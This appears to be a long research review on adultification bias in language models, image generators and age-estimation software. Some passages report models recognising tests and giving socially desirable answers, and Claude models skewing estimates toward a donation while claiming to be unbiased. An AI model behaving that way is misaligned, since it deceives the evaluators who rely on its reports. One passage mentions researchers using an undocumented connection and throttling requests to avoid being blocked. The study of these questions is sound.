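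Small changes in wording can matter even more. Lin describes a test of whether GPT-4 could predict what someone with a mistaken belief would think. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when the test placed an object on a box instead of in it. A result from a single version of the lipstick case could depend just as much on its wording.

The number of models tested limits what researchers can conclude about models in general. According to *GYROval*, a significance test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time when it compares 11 to 20 models. Castleman and Korolova used four models in their decision scenarios, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. Models from the same company probably share training data and methods, so these four are not fully independent.

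### Comparing girls with boys

Castleman and Korolova define adultification as arising from the combination of a girl's race and gender. Testing that idea requires comparing the racial gap among girls with the racial gap among boys:

race-by-gender contrast = (Black girls − White girls) − (Black boys − White boys)

Suppose a model recommends suspension for 60% of Black girls and 40% of White girls, a gap of 20 percentage points. If it does so for 70% of Black boys and 50% of White boys, their gap is also 20 points, and the contrast, the girls' gap minus the boys' gap, is zero. Race makes the same difference for both sexes, but Black girls are still treated worse than White girls. If the figures for boys are 55% and 50%, the contrast is 15 points, and race makes more difference for girls.

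The contrast can be negative even when Black girls look older than White girls. In the experiment with the school police officer, the racial age gap was about 0.3 years for girls and 0.9 years for boys, which gives a contrast of −0.6 years. Those estimates are too uncertain to show that the gap is bigger for boys, but they don't support the idea that being a girl adds to it.

Castleman and Korolova tested no boys, so their experiments can show a racial difference among girls but not whether gender adds to it. Their language-model tests also included Asian and Latina girls, which helps show whether models treat all girls from minorities alike.

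An experiment that adds boys needs more names in each group to be equally precise. The contrast combines four averages instead of two, so its margin of error is about 1.4 times that of a single gap. In the example with 25 names per group, the margin would grow from about 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the researcher would need twice as many names in each group to bring it back to 0.3. A small experiment that finds no contrast is therefore weak evidence that gender makes no difference.

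The upper limit of a scale can also make a racial gap look larger among girls than among boys. If a model already recommends suspension for 90% of White boys, its rate for Black boys can be at most 10 points higher, so a 20-point gap among girls will look specific to girls whatever its cause. The questions must also measure the same thing for both sexes. People use "sassy", one of the traits Castleman and Korolova asked about, mostly for girls and women, so a low rating for boys may be weak evidence of how mature they seem.

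### The dispute over what the scores mean

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language model benchmarks, traces formal assessments of construct validity to psychological tests of things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Researchers disagree about how much evidence of construct validity a test of model bias needs.

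One view is that a harmful pattern in a model's output matters regardless of its cause. If a school suspends a girl on a model's advice but would have given her detention had her name been Erin, she loses days of school whether or not the model has anything resembling a human stereotype.

The opposing view is that a model's score on a human scale has no established meaning, because psychologists calibrate a scale on a particular population that does not include models. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare such testing to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

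A model's scores can also look human for trivial reasons. Sühr and colleagues note that a model can get a middling personality score by repeating one answer, because some questions are scored in reverse. The same could happen with Goff's innocence scale, where three of the seven questions are scored in reverse. A model that answered 7 to every question would score 4.43, close to the 4.50 that students gave White children aged 10–13.

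Sühr and colleagues want researchers to test for measurement invariance, which here means checking whether a test measures the same thing in models as in people. This is difficult because the check needs many respondents who differ from one another, and fifty runs of one model differ only by chance. Researchers also have not agreed whether a model should count as one individual or a whole population.

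The best evidence for caution comes from *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), which gave 17 models established human tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with how the models handled everyday tasks. For racism, the task was to recommend neighbourhoods to Black and White people moving to large American cities.

As in people, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of .47, but the scores did not predict the models' behaviour. Models with lower racism scores tended, if anything, to show more racial bias in their housing advice, and so did larger models compared with smaller ones from the same family. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed many answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer to only 19% of the sexism questions.

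Jung and colleagues used only one task for each concept, and correlations based on so few models are imprecise. Even so, their results make it unsafe to assume that a model that scores well on an innocence scale will treat Black girls fairly. Castleman and Korolova were also cautious, calling their ratings an "initial litmus test". Most of the models they tested also rated Black girls as sweeter, kinder and gentler than White girls, so a higher rating does not by itself indicate adultification.

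In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement. Their approach would let researchers keep the concept of adultification without reusing a scale written for human respondents. Researchers start with the broad concept, define it explicitly in terms of things anyone can observe, and only then build a test. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups, which they define through patterns such as comparing people to animals.

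To measure adultification, a researcher might count how often a model calls a 13-year-old a "young woman" or suggests calling the police before her parents. Black women and girls could dispute this choice of behaviors before anyone builds the test. The score would describe the model's output without assuming that the model has a human trait. Wallach and colleagues explicitly warn against naively applying tests designed for humans to AI systems, and agree with Sühr and colleagues on this point.

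A test that focuses on harm still needs to be valid. Researchers must specify which outputs they want to generalize to, such as those from typical use or from deliberate attempts to provoke the system. Few teachers would ask a model to invent two pupils and suspend exactly one, so a racial difference in that task may not predict the advice a teacher gets about two real pupils.

Harsher punishment alone also does not establish adultification. A model might recommend suspension because it associates Black-sounding names with violence, without treating the girl as older or less in need of care. Lin argues that stronger claims need stronger evidence. Evidence that a model's internal processes resemble human ones should include tests of whether altering those processes changes the model's behaviour.

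The argument from harm is persuasive when a test measures decisions that affect a girl and resembles real use. When the test instead collects ratings on a borrowed scale, the objection about validity is stronger, because a rating matters mainly if it predicts something else.

Using a measure can itself cause harm. Wallach and colleagues warn that a developer who suppresses text flagged as demeaning may also censor text that people need. For example, a filter for adultification could stop a model from helping a Black girl write about being treated like an adult.

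### Models that recognise the test

The Georgetown researchers could hide their survey's purpose from respondents, but that is harder with models that can define adultification bias. A model that connects a question about Black girls' innocence with this research may give the answer its developers would approve of but respond differently when a teacher asks it for help.

Models have learned a great deal about psychological questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four popular ones. The models averaged 0.94 out of 1 for accuracy when asked which trait each question measured. When told to produce a particular score, GPT-5 came within about 0.1 points per question, whereas random answers would miss by about two points. None of the four questionnaires measured adultification, and models were more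 familiar with the more widely used ones, so they may be less familiar with Goff's scale. The models were also told which scores to aim for, so the results don't show that they would adjust their scores unprompted.

Some evidence suggests that models change their answers when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) describes an experiment that varied how many personality questions a model saw. When models could infer that they were being evaluated, their answers shifted towards desirable traits, such as being outgoing. Rewording the questions and shuffling their order did not remove the effect. Asking one question per conversation may help, but a single question that names a race could be enough to reveal the purpose of the test.

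Another option is to remove the obviously good answer. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models choose between pairs of equally desirable statements. The models showed substantially less bias towards answers that made them look good than they did on ordinary rating scales. A test for adultification might ask whether "independent" or "cheerful" better describes the girl in a case, once researchers have checked that people find the two words equally flattering.

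Models can also recognise written cases as tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Because the models were asked directly, these figures are closer to an upper limit on how often they would notice a test unprompted. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results.

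More realistic cases can change the result. In the hiring experiments in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included details such as a company's name and culture. Differences in interview rates then reached 12%. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports that these biases favoured Black and female candidates, so realism will not necessarily reveal a bias against Black girls. The added details may also have changed the decisions for reasons other than making the test harder to recognise.

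A model's own account of whether race affected its answer is unreliable. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive money if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often revised their estimates until they landed on the side that triggered the donation, while repeatedly stating that they were unbiased. The researchers detected the bias by switching which side triggered the donation and comparing the estimates. An adultification test similarly compares answers about the same girl under different names.

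## Apparent age in generated images of girls

Castleman and Korolova used four image generators to make pictures of Black and White girls of the same stated ages, then had people guess how old the girls looked. Black girls tended to look older than White girls in pictures from two of the generators. However, the largest gaps were for 18-year-olds, who are legally adults. At ages 10 and 14, Black girls looked older in some comparisons and White girls looked older in others.

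### Four generators and 192 raters

The four image generators were Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Meta's generator. Each prompt asked for a Black or White girl aged 10, 14 or 18 in a dress and described her with one of three adjectives. The researchers collected 20 images for each combination of race, age and adjective, or 360 per generator, with 60 for each race at each age.

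The prompts named the girl's race because generators otherwise produce few Black girls. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators and found that young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, about a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found a similar problem in newer commercial systems. Over 96% of the people that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 produced from neutral prompts were White.

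In January 2025, Castleman and Korolova recruited 192 American raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Half were women. A third were White, a third Black, and the rest Asian or of another race, a far more mixed group than Goff's students and police officers. For each girl, six raters estimated her age in years and then answered questions about her clothing.

By these numbers, each person rated about 45 images, all from one generator. Because the researchers distributed the images at random, nearly every rater must have judged both Black and White girls. A rater who overestimates everyone's age therefore adds little to the racial age gap. But only about 48 people rated each generator's images, so the differences between generators may partly come from who rated them.

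The raters agreed well, scoring .71 to .72 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But raters can score high by agreeing that the 18-year-olds look older than the 10-year-olds, even if they disagree about differences of a year or two.

### The gaps at 10, 14 and 18

The table gives the racial age gap in years, with positive numbers where Black girls looked older. The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons, and gaps without a p-value were not significant at the 10% level.

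| Prompted age | Meta | Playground | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 (p < .1) | 0.23 | −1.24 (p < .01) | −0.40 |
| 14 | 1.16 (p < .05) | 0.84 (p < .1) | −0.52 | −2.69 |
| 18 | 2.21 (p < .01) | 3.47 (p < .01) | 2.47 (p < .01) | −0.54 |

Only two of the eight gaps for girls aged 10 and 14 are significant at the 5% level. Black 14-year-olds looked more than a year older than White ones in Meta's images, while Black 10-year-olds looked more than a year younger than White ones in Stable Diffusion's. Averaged across the four generators, Black girls looked about 0.3 years younger than White girls at these two ages and about 1.9 years older at 18. In their tests of language models, Castleman and Korolova required a p-value below .01 to conclude that a model showed adultification. By that standard, none of the gaps in which Black girls under 18 looked older would count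 as adultification.

The results at age 18 are much stronger but less relevant to adultification, which concerns children. An image of an 18-year-old who looks 21 shows an adult as slightly older. The generators may make Black women look older at any age. Researchers could check this by also requesting images of women aged 25 and 35. If the gap is the same at those ages, it isn't specific to childhood.

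In the table, Stable Diffusion's gap changes direction with age, and at 18 it is larger than Meta's. The published summaries oversimplify these results. The paper concludes that Stable Diffusion and FLUX do not show the bias found in the other two generators.

FLUX's gap at 14 is the second largest in the table, yet it isn't significant. With 60 images per race, a gap that large would miss significance only if the apparent ages had a standard deviation of roughly eight years, which is hard to believe for pictures of "14-year-olds". Either the test used a much coarser unit than single images, or the paper misprints the gap or its significance.

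A generator can also show a positive gap without making Black girls look older than requested. The paper prints randomly chosen examples with their average age estimates. All 16 girls who were supposed to be 10 or 14 looked younger than the requested age, by nearly four years on average, and one who was supposed to be 10 looked about 4. *Aligned Generative Models Exhibit Adultification Bias*, Castleman and Korolova's summary of their study, suggests that Stable Diffusion and FLUX may infantilize girls of both races.

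If, for example, a generator's Black "14-year-olds" look 12 and its White "14-year-olds" look 11, the racial age gap is +1 year, even though the Black girls look closer to the age in the prompt. The gap still matters, because a viewer who sees both pictures sees a Black girl who looks older than the White girl. But the error is different from the one in Goff's experiments, where raters mistook 13-year-old boys for much older teenagers.

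The raters also scored clothing from 1 (not at all revealing) to 5. Scores were higher for Black girls in images from Meta (by 0.20 to 0.27 points) and Playground (by 0.51 to 0.77), with no significant racial difference for Stable Diffusion or FLUX. Only Meta's generator refused any prompts, and its refusal rates did not differ significantly by race.

### Why neutral prompts are better

Castleman and Korolova used sexualised adjectives in the prompts because their hypothesis concerned sexualisation as well as age, but these words make the age results harder to interpret. People use them mainly for adults, so they may make a girl look older than the stated age. Both races got the same adjectives, but the effect may be stronger for one of them. For example, if the words appear more often in captions of Black women than of White women, they could make a Black girl look older even in a generator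 that would draw both girls the same age without them. The published gaps average over the three adjectives, so a reader cannot tell whether one of them produced most of the effect.

A prompt word unrelated to age can change how old the people in generated images look. Wei and colleagues requested portraits of "a person" and then added an emotion, such as sad or fearful, to the prompt. Adding negative emotions shifted the faces towards middle-aged White men.

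A better prompt would request a school portrait of a 14-year-old Black girl in a plain navy sweater, facing the camera, with only the race and age changed between versions. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of wording for people in general. It requested an ID-style photograph with a neutral expression and a clean background, which made race and skin tone easier to classify. In a test of apparent age, such wording would also keep an evening gown or a dramatic pose from making one girl look grown. Generated school portraits are easier to compare with real photographs of children because they resemble them.

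Neutral wording is also safer. A study of apparent age does not need sexualised pictures of children, which can distress raters and may be illegal. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people rate 1,200 images generated from prompts about adults' looks. Images of women from neutral descriptions scored lower for sexual content than those from unflattering ones. Whether a description was flattering, unflattering or neutral had no overall effect on judged age, but the study did not compare sexualised prompts with neutral ones.

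Neutral wording does not always prevent sexual content, since Dinkar and colleagues found some in 22% of their images overall. Researchers should specify ordinary clothing and screen the pictures before anyone rates them.

The uniformity of school portraits may hide a bias that appears in other pictures. A generator might give Black girls and other girls equally young faces when they all wear navy sweaters, but give a Black girl at a bus stop the height, clothes and make-up of a woman. A study could start with portraits and then add everyday scenes, some with prompts that don't specify clothing. A gap in apparent age that appears only in the everyday scenes would come from how the generator dresses and poses the girls.

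Generators may also draw nearly the same face repeatedly, so 60 images may show far fewer than 60 different girls. Mucher and colleagues measured how similar the images in a group were to each other. The same check would show whether an age gap depends on a few repeated faces.

### A generated girl has no true age

A girl in a generated image has no age except the one in the prompt, and some researchers treat that as her true age. In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) used image generators to make selfies of people of 212 nationalities, aged 10 to 78, and estimated their ages with software. For prompted ages of 10 to 19, one program's estimates differed from the prompt by 1.9 years on average for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and by 4.8 years for FLUX.1-dev. The errors could come from either the generator or the program.

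Comparing Black and White girls with the same prompted age avoids the need for a true age but leaves two possible sources for the gap:

gap in generated images = difference in what the generator drew + difference in how raters see Black and White girls

The second part is the bias that the human studies set out to measure.

Real photographs can help separate the two parts. Suppose raters judge Black girls to be 1.2 years older than White girls in generated images, and the same raters judge real Black girls to be 0.5 years older than real White girls of the same age. Then:

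gap left for the generator = 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 years

This assumes the raters' bias is the same for both kinds of picture, which may not be true. Generated faces often have unnaturally smooth skin, and raters who can't find the usual signs of age may rely more on stereotypes. The bias would then be larger for generated images, perhaps 0.8 years, and the generator would account for only 0.4 years. Mixing real and generated portraits in one survey, with matching clothes, poses and lighting, would make the assumption more plausible.

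Some of the 0.5-year gap in real photographs could reflect a real difference in appearance rather than bias, because Black girls begin puberty earlier on average. The remaining 0.7 years is therefore best understood as the generator's exaggeration of the difference these raters see between real girls.

The correction can also make the generator look worse. In the Californian photographs of 12-year-olds, students judged Black girls to be 0.87 years younger than White girls, although that estimate is very uncertain. If the raters in the example did the same, the calculation would be:

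gap left for the generator = 1.2 − (−0.87) = 2.07 years

The raters' judgements would then have understated the difference in the pictures. Bias among the raters Castleman and Korolova recruited could therefore have shrunk the published gaps as easily as inflated them.

Calibration also makes the result less precise, because both gaps have a margin of error. If the margins are 0.5 years for the generated images and 0.6 years for the real photographs, the margin for the difference between the gaps is about 0.8 years. The estimate of 0.7 years could then easily be due to chance, although the original gap of 1.2 years was clearly above zero. A study that calibrates therefore needs more faces of both kinds.

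Castleman and Korolova used no real photographs in their survey, so nobody can divide their gaps this way, but raters' bias alone is unlikely to explain them. They recruited all the raters in the same way, and a general tendency to see Black girls as older should have affected every generator about equally. At 18, however, Playground's gap was four years larger than FLUX's. Some of that difference may come from having different raters, but most of it presumably comes from the pictures.

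Novikov and colleagues used the same program to estimate ages in real and generated faces. Its errors differed more between demographic groups for the generated faces, which suggests that generators add differences of their own. These differences did not always make Black people look older. For one generator, the estimates for people of African nationalities were nearly two years below the prompted age, while North Americans often looked too old. These figures combine all ages and both sexes, and nationality is only a rough guide to race.

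### Hair, dress and captions

An age gap that comes from the pictures themselves can have several causes, including clothing. The prompts specified a dress but not its style, and a long formal gown suggests a different age from a cotton sundress. The two generators that put Black girls in more revealing clothes also tended to make them look older.

Clothing cannot fully explain the gap in apparent age, though. Stable Diffusion made Black 18-year-olds look about two and a half years older without a significant difference in clothing. In Playground's images, the clothing gap grew only from 0.51 at age 10 to 0.77 at age 18, while the gap in apparent age grew from 0.23 to 3.47 years.

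Hair is harder to control because a generator asked to give every girl a ponytail may draw a child's ponytail for one girl and a sleek, adult style for another. Identical hair would also not be a fair test of ordinary use, since braids and beads are common on Black girls. A more informative design would request several common hairstyles for each race and check whether the gap in apparent age depends on them. Raters could also see the same faces with the hair cropped out.

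The images and captions used to train a generator may also contribute to the gap. People often call grown women "girls" in captions, for instance in hair tutorials or fashion photographs. If they do this more often with Black women, the phrase "Black girl" will shift the generator's output towards older faces. The effect should be strongest at 18, when "girl" can mean either a teenager or a young woman, and three of the four generators had their largest gaps at that age. Replacing "girl" with "child" or "eighth-grade student" in the prompts would test this explanation.

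A shortage of training photographs of Black children could have a similar effect. Few captions give a child's exact age, so a generator has few examples from which to learn what a 14-year-old looks like. If its training images include many White children but few Black ones, it may draw a Black 14-year-old partly from pictures of Black adults. Researchers could look for this in generators whose training images are public by counting the captions that mention Black and White children and checking how old the children look.

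These explanations don't require anything in the generator that resembles a belief about Black girls' innocence, but they would call for different fixes. A developer could address a shortage by adding photographs of Black children, but that would do little if the problem were that adults had been captioned as girls.

### Software instead of human raters

Paying people to rate images is expensive, and Castleman and Korolova first tried automated methods, including asking a language model to judge the images. They rejected these methods because the results didn't describe the images faithfully. They also worried that language models misrepresent social groups.

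Programs built to analyse faces are more consistent, but many are too crude for this purpose. Wei and colleagues used FairFace, which sorts faces into age bands. It chose the right band for 86% of real faces in a set without children or adolescents, but averaged 73% across that set and two others that include them. Most of its mistakes put faces in a neighbouring band. That was acceptable for their study of broad patterns, but in a study of adultification it could mean classifying a teenager as an adult. The bands could also hide a two-year gap in apparent age between two girls if both fell into the band for ages 10 to 19.

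Programs that estimate age in years avoid the problem of bands but can disagree about the same pictures. Novikov and colleagues counted estimates that were more than 11 years from the prompted age. For FLUX's images, one program's estimates were too low by that margin in about 2% to 3% of cases and too high in 3% to 5%. For the other program, the share was above 8% to 10% in each direction. A study's result could therefore depend on which program it used.

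A program that estimates age needs the same calibration as a human rater. It may overestimate the ages of real Black girls, so researchers need to know its accuracy on real photographs, by race and sex, before they can interpret its estimates for generated images. It can rate thousands of images, covering many more faces and prompts than a human survey could. People could then rate a small random sample to check whether they find the same gap as the program.

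### Newer generators and video

No published study appears to have repeated these age estimates with newer generators. In late 2026, Mucher and colleagues compared nine earlier audits of image generators and described only one, by Castleman and Korolova, as examining adultification. Mucher and colleagues' own audit included Google's Imagen 4 Fast but measured race, skin tone and similarity between images instead of age.

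In their tests, Imagen 4 Fast produced lighter and more uniform skin tones than the other two generators. Skin tone was inconsistently related to age estimates in the Californian photographs, so two generators could produce different age gaps partly because they draw Black girls with different skin tones. Researchers could measure the skin tone in each image and report whether the age gap changes with it.

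The University of Maryland's *UMD Researcher Works to Analyze and Reduce Stereotypes of Black Girls* describes recent research on a different question. Education professor Jennifer Turner and Amani Danridge-Boston explored how users can get more authentic and affirming images of Black girls from ChatGPT. Their advice could help a teacher who wants an illustration, but users who don't write careful instructions may still get stereotyped images.

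Research on video has barely begun. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) examined associations between groups and ideas in OpenAI's video generator, and claims to be the first study to quantify such social biases in video. It did not examine how old girls look. Video would give raters more evidence of age than a portrait, since the way a girl moves, and her voice if there is sound, can also suggest how old she is. Researchers could show one group the clip and another a single frame to test whether movement adds to the gap.

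### Legal limits on the research

The main American and British laws on AI-generated images of children concern sexual material, so they do not prohibit researchers from generating an ordinary school portrait of a fictional girl. Sexualised prompts risk producing illegal images, because researchers cannot be sure what a generator will produce.

In 1996, the US Congress banned computer-generated sexual images that appeared to show children, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban on purely fictional ones in 2002. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026) explains that Congress then passed a narrower law in 2003. Federal law now covers computer-generated images of sexually explicit conduct that are "indistinguishable" from images of a real minor. It also covers altered pictures of identifiable children, so researchers have reason to be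 especially careful when they edit real photographs.

That definition depends on how the person looks, so writing "18-year-old" in a prompt does not remove the risk. In one group of images from Castleman and Korolova's study, the supposed 18-year-olds looked 15.9 years old on average.

A legitimate research purpose may not protect people who test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that no federal protection existed for companies or researchers who do this testing. Arkansas has an exception for testing, but it offers no defence against federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford has proposed a narrow federal exemption and suggested limiting it to a company's employees and contractors, so that offenders could not pose as researchers. That limit would exclude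 independent academics, who carried out the only study of adultification in image generators.

AI-generated abuse images are already illegal to make, possess or distribute in the UK, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The Act adds an offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator optimised to create them. It also lets a minister permit particular organisations to possess such generators for purposes like safety testing. A university team cannot assume that it has this permission, and only some of the Act's provisions came into force in June 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, the German researchers Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn that providing a generative model can expose researchers, as well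 as companies, to legal risk.

Companies' safeguards restrict the research further. Castleman and Korolova had to leave out Google's Imagen because it refused so many requests for pictures of minors. They reached Meta's generator through an undocumented connection and limited their requests to avoid being blocked. The published evidence therefore comes mostly from generators that anyone can download and run, and it may not apply to the commercial systems that refuse such requests. Those systems might refuse requests for neutral school portraits more often than researchers hope, since a company may block all realistic pictures of children. In that case, only the company or a tester it authorises could measure the gap.

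## Models estimating age from real photographs

Software that estimates age from a photograph can take the place of the students and police officers in Goff's experiments. Real children have birth dates, so the same formula for age error applies. In US government tests, most programs overestimated the ages of teenage girls, and did so more for those born in West Africa than in Eastern Europe. However, the tests grouped people by region of birth rather than by race, and the regional results leave out everyone born in the United States.

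### The official evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of age-estimation programs on about 11 million photographs, including visa pictures, mugshots and webcam pictures from border crossings. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, and its August 2025 update covers 33 programs. The table gives five programs' average errors, in years, for 16-year-olds in portraits from US immigration offices. Each gap is the error for West Africa minus the error for Eastern Europe.

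| Program | Girls, West Africa | Girls, Eastern Europe | Gap for girls | Gap for boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| cyberlink-001 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| cvut-003 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| nominder-001 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| ondato-001 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The gap was larger for girls than for boys in all five programs, although for cyberlink-001 the difference could easily be due to chance. The photograph studies with human raters barely covered girls of this age.

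NIST also counts how often a program judges a 17-year-old to be 25 or older. For 25 of the 33 programs, this error was most common among girls born in West Africa, out of 12 groups defined by sex and region. One Innovatrics program made the error for 22% of these girls and 2% of East European girls, and one Idemia program did so for 7% and 3%. Four programs made it more often for East European girls than for West African girls, including one from Dermalog (31% against 7%).

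*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one program classified 84% of 17-year-old West African boys as 25 or older, compared with 6% of East European boys. The 84% figure is misleading because the program is an outlier, and the rate for West African boys was 10% in the same developer's next version. A gap in one version of a product may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in the next.

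Newer programs seem to be improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the programs NIST added in May 2026. Three months earlier, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark Shufti makes debut*, a program from the company ROC had the lowest errors for people born in West Africa, at 2.9 years for females and 2.5 for males. These are mean absolute errors, which count a guess three years too high the same as one three years too low, so they don't show whether the program still overestimates the ages of West African girls.

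### Region of birth is not race

Hanaoka and colleagues use country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity and include only countries where it is fairly reliable. They exclude the United States, the United Kingdom and France because of large-scale immigration from other continents. The results therefore don't cover Black girls from the United States or the White girls with whom American research would compare them. The West African group combines eight countries, each with its own mix of ethnic groups.

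Recorded ages may be less reliable for people from countries where many births go unregistered. If a girl's papers give her age as 16 but she is 18, a model that correctly estimates 18 appears to overestimate her age by two years. Such errors could inflate the measured gap between groups.

The gap also can't be attributed to skin tone, because NIST did not measure it. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that lighting and camera settings change how skin looks in a photograph, and that a program can respond to many other features, such as cheekbones or jaw shape.

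### How training data can create a gap

If a face gives little information about age, the program's safest guess is close to the average age in its training photographs. Programs therefore tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of older people. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports that the average error on AgeDB, a public collection of photographs, was almost zero overall but ranged from +3.3 years for the youngest people to −4.8 years for the oldest.

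A shortage of Black girls in the training photographs could strengthen this pull towards the average for them. A simplified model is:

estimate = (w × age suggested by the face) + ((1 − w) × average training age)

Here w is how much the program relies on the face. Suppose the average training age is 35, and w is 0.9 for White girls and women but 0.8 for Black girls and women, because the program has seen fewer of them. For 16-year-olds who look their age:

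White girl: (0.9 × 16) + (0.1 × 35) = 17.9

Black girl: (0.8 × 16) + (0.2 × 35) = 19.8

The calculation gives a racial age gap of 1.9 years without using any information about innocence or behaviour. For 54-year-olds, the same weights give 52.1 for a White woman and 50.2 for a Black woman, a gap of −1.9 years. In a test with equal numbers of both ages, the average gap would be zero.

In NIST's tests, the program cvut-002 estimated West African girls to be 2.3 years older than East European girls at age 16, relative to their true ages, but estimated West African women to be 4.3 years younger than East European women at 52. A general tendency to estimate Black women as older would not produce that reversal. The reversal is consistent with a shortage of training photographs, though it doesn't rule out a bias that affects only children.

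Counting the Black faces in a training set is not enough, because few of them may be girls' faces. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025) reports that Black men make up 67% of MORPH II, a collection that researchers use to train and test age-estimation models.

Training can also pass on human bias directly. The national ID study found that a program's estimates were closer to the ages people had guessed from the photographs (an average difference of 4.22 years) than to the true ages (4.75). If a developer uses guessed ages as training labels and the people guessing see Black girls as older, the program will learn to do the same.

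Research that compares only accuracy can miss a racial age gap. *Hierarchical Attention-based Age Estimation and Bias Estimation* (2021) describes an early study in which programs were consistently more accurate for men than for women, with no consistent effect of ethnicity. But if a program judged every Black girl three years too old and every White girl three years too young, its mean absolute error would be three years for both groups, while the racial age gap would be six years.

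### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from text as well as pictures, so they might connect a Black girl's face with what people write about Black girls. *VLAgeBench* (2026), which tests how well such models estimate age without special training, describes the subject as underexplored and warns that these models show demographic bias.

*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) compared how readily five models answered "yes" when asked whether people in pictures had various personality traits. The models tended to attribute negative traits to people with darker skin and positive traits to people with lighter skin. This suggests that a face alone can lead a model to judge someone more harshly, but the test did not ask for ages in years.

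To provide evidence about adultification, a study would have to report whether a model overestimates or underestimates age, and give separate results for Black girls under 18. An average for all Black people or all females could be based mostly on adults, for whom the gap in age errors may be reversed.

### One photograph, several accusations

An ordinary age-estimation program receives only a picture, so an accusation cannot influence its estimate. A vision-language model can read a police account alongside the photograph, as Goff's raters did. Unlike a person, who would remember the girl's face, the model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can show it the same girl with no accusation, with a misdemeanour and with a felony, and repeat each version many times.

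Suppose researchers have photographs of 40 Black and 40 White girls aged 13 to 17. In the version without an accusation, the text describes the girl reporting a lost bicycle, so that every version includes a short story. The invented results below are average age errors in years.

| Account | Black girls | White girls | Racial age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accusation | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Misdemeanour | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
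| Felony | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

A felony charge adds 1.9 years to the estimates for Black girls and 0.2 years to those for White girls:

extra effect of a felony charge for Black girls = 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7 years

This matches the pattern among the students in Goff's study, who gave higher age estimates after a felony charge only for Black boys. If the gap were instead 2.1 years in every row, it would look like ordinary estimation error, perhaps caused by too few training photographs. If a felony charge raised the estimates equally for both races, the model might have learned that people accused of serious crimes are usually older.

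Using the same photographs with and without a felony charge also gives a more precise estimate of how the charge changes the racial gap in age errors. Suppose age errors vary between girls of the same race with a standard deviation of two years, but the effect of the charge varies by half a year. The margin of error is then about 0.9 years for the gap without a charge and 0.2 years for the change in the gap when a charge is added. The researchers could be confident that the charge widened the gap, but not that the model estimated higher ages for Black girls without it.

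Several photographs of each girl would help too, because one unflattering picture could easily add more to her apparent age than the bias under study. Rijo describes a NIST test of age-estimation programs on self-portraits that one man took daily, in the same way, for a decade. Even the most consistent program's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years.

### Consent, familiar pictures and refusals

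The experiment attaches false accusations to the faces of real children. Parents and girls would need to know this, and whether a company would receive the pictures, before agreeing. A false record of armed robbery next to a girl's photograph could hurt her if it leaked. Researchers can reduce the risk by running an openly available model on their own computers. They could also ask adults, who can consent for themselves, to donate childhood photographs with known dates, although old clothes and faded prints might affect the estimates.

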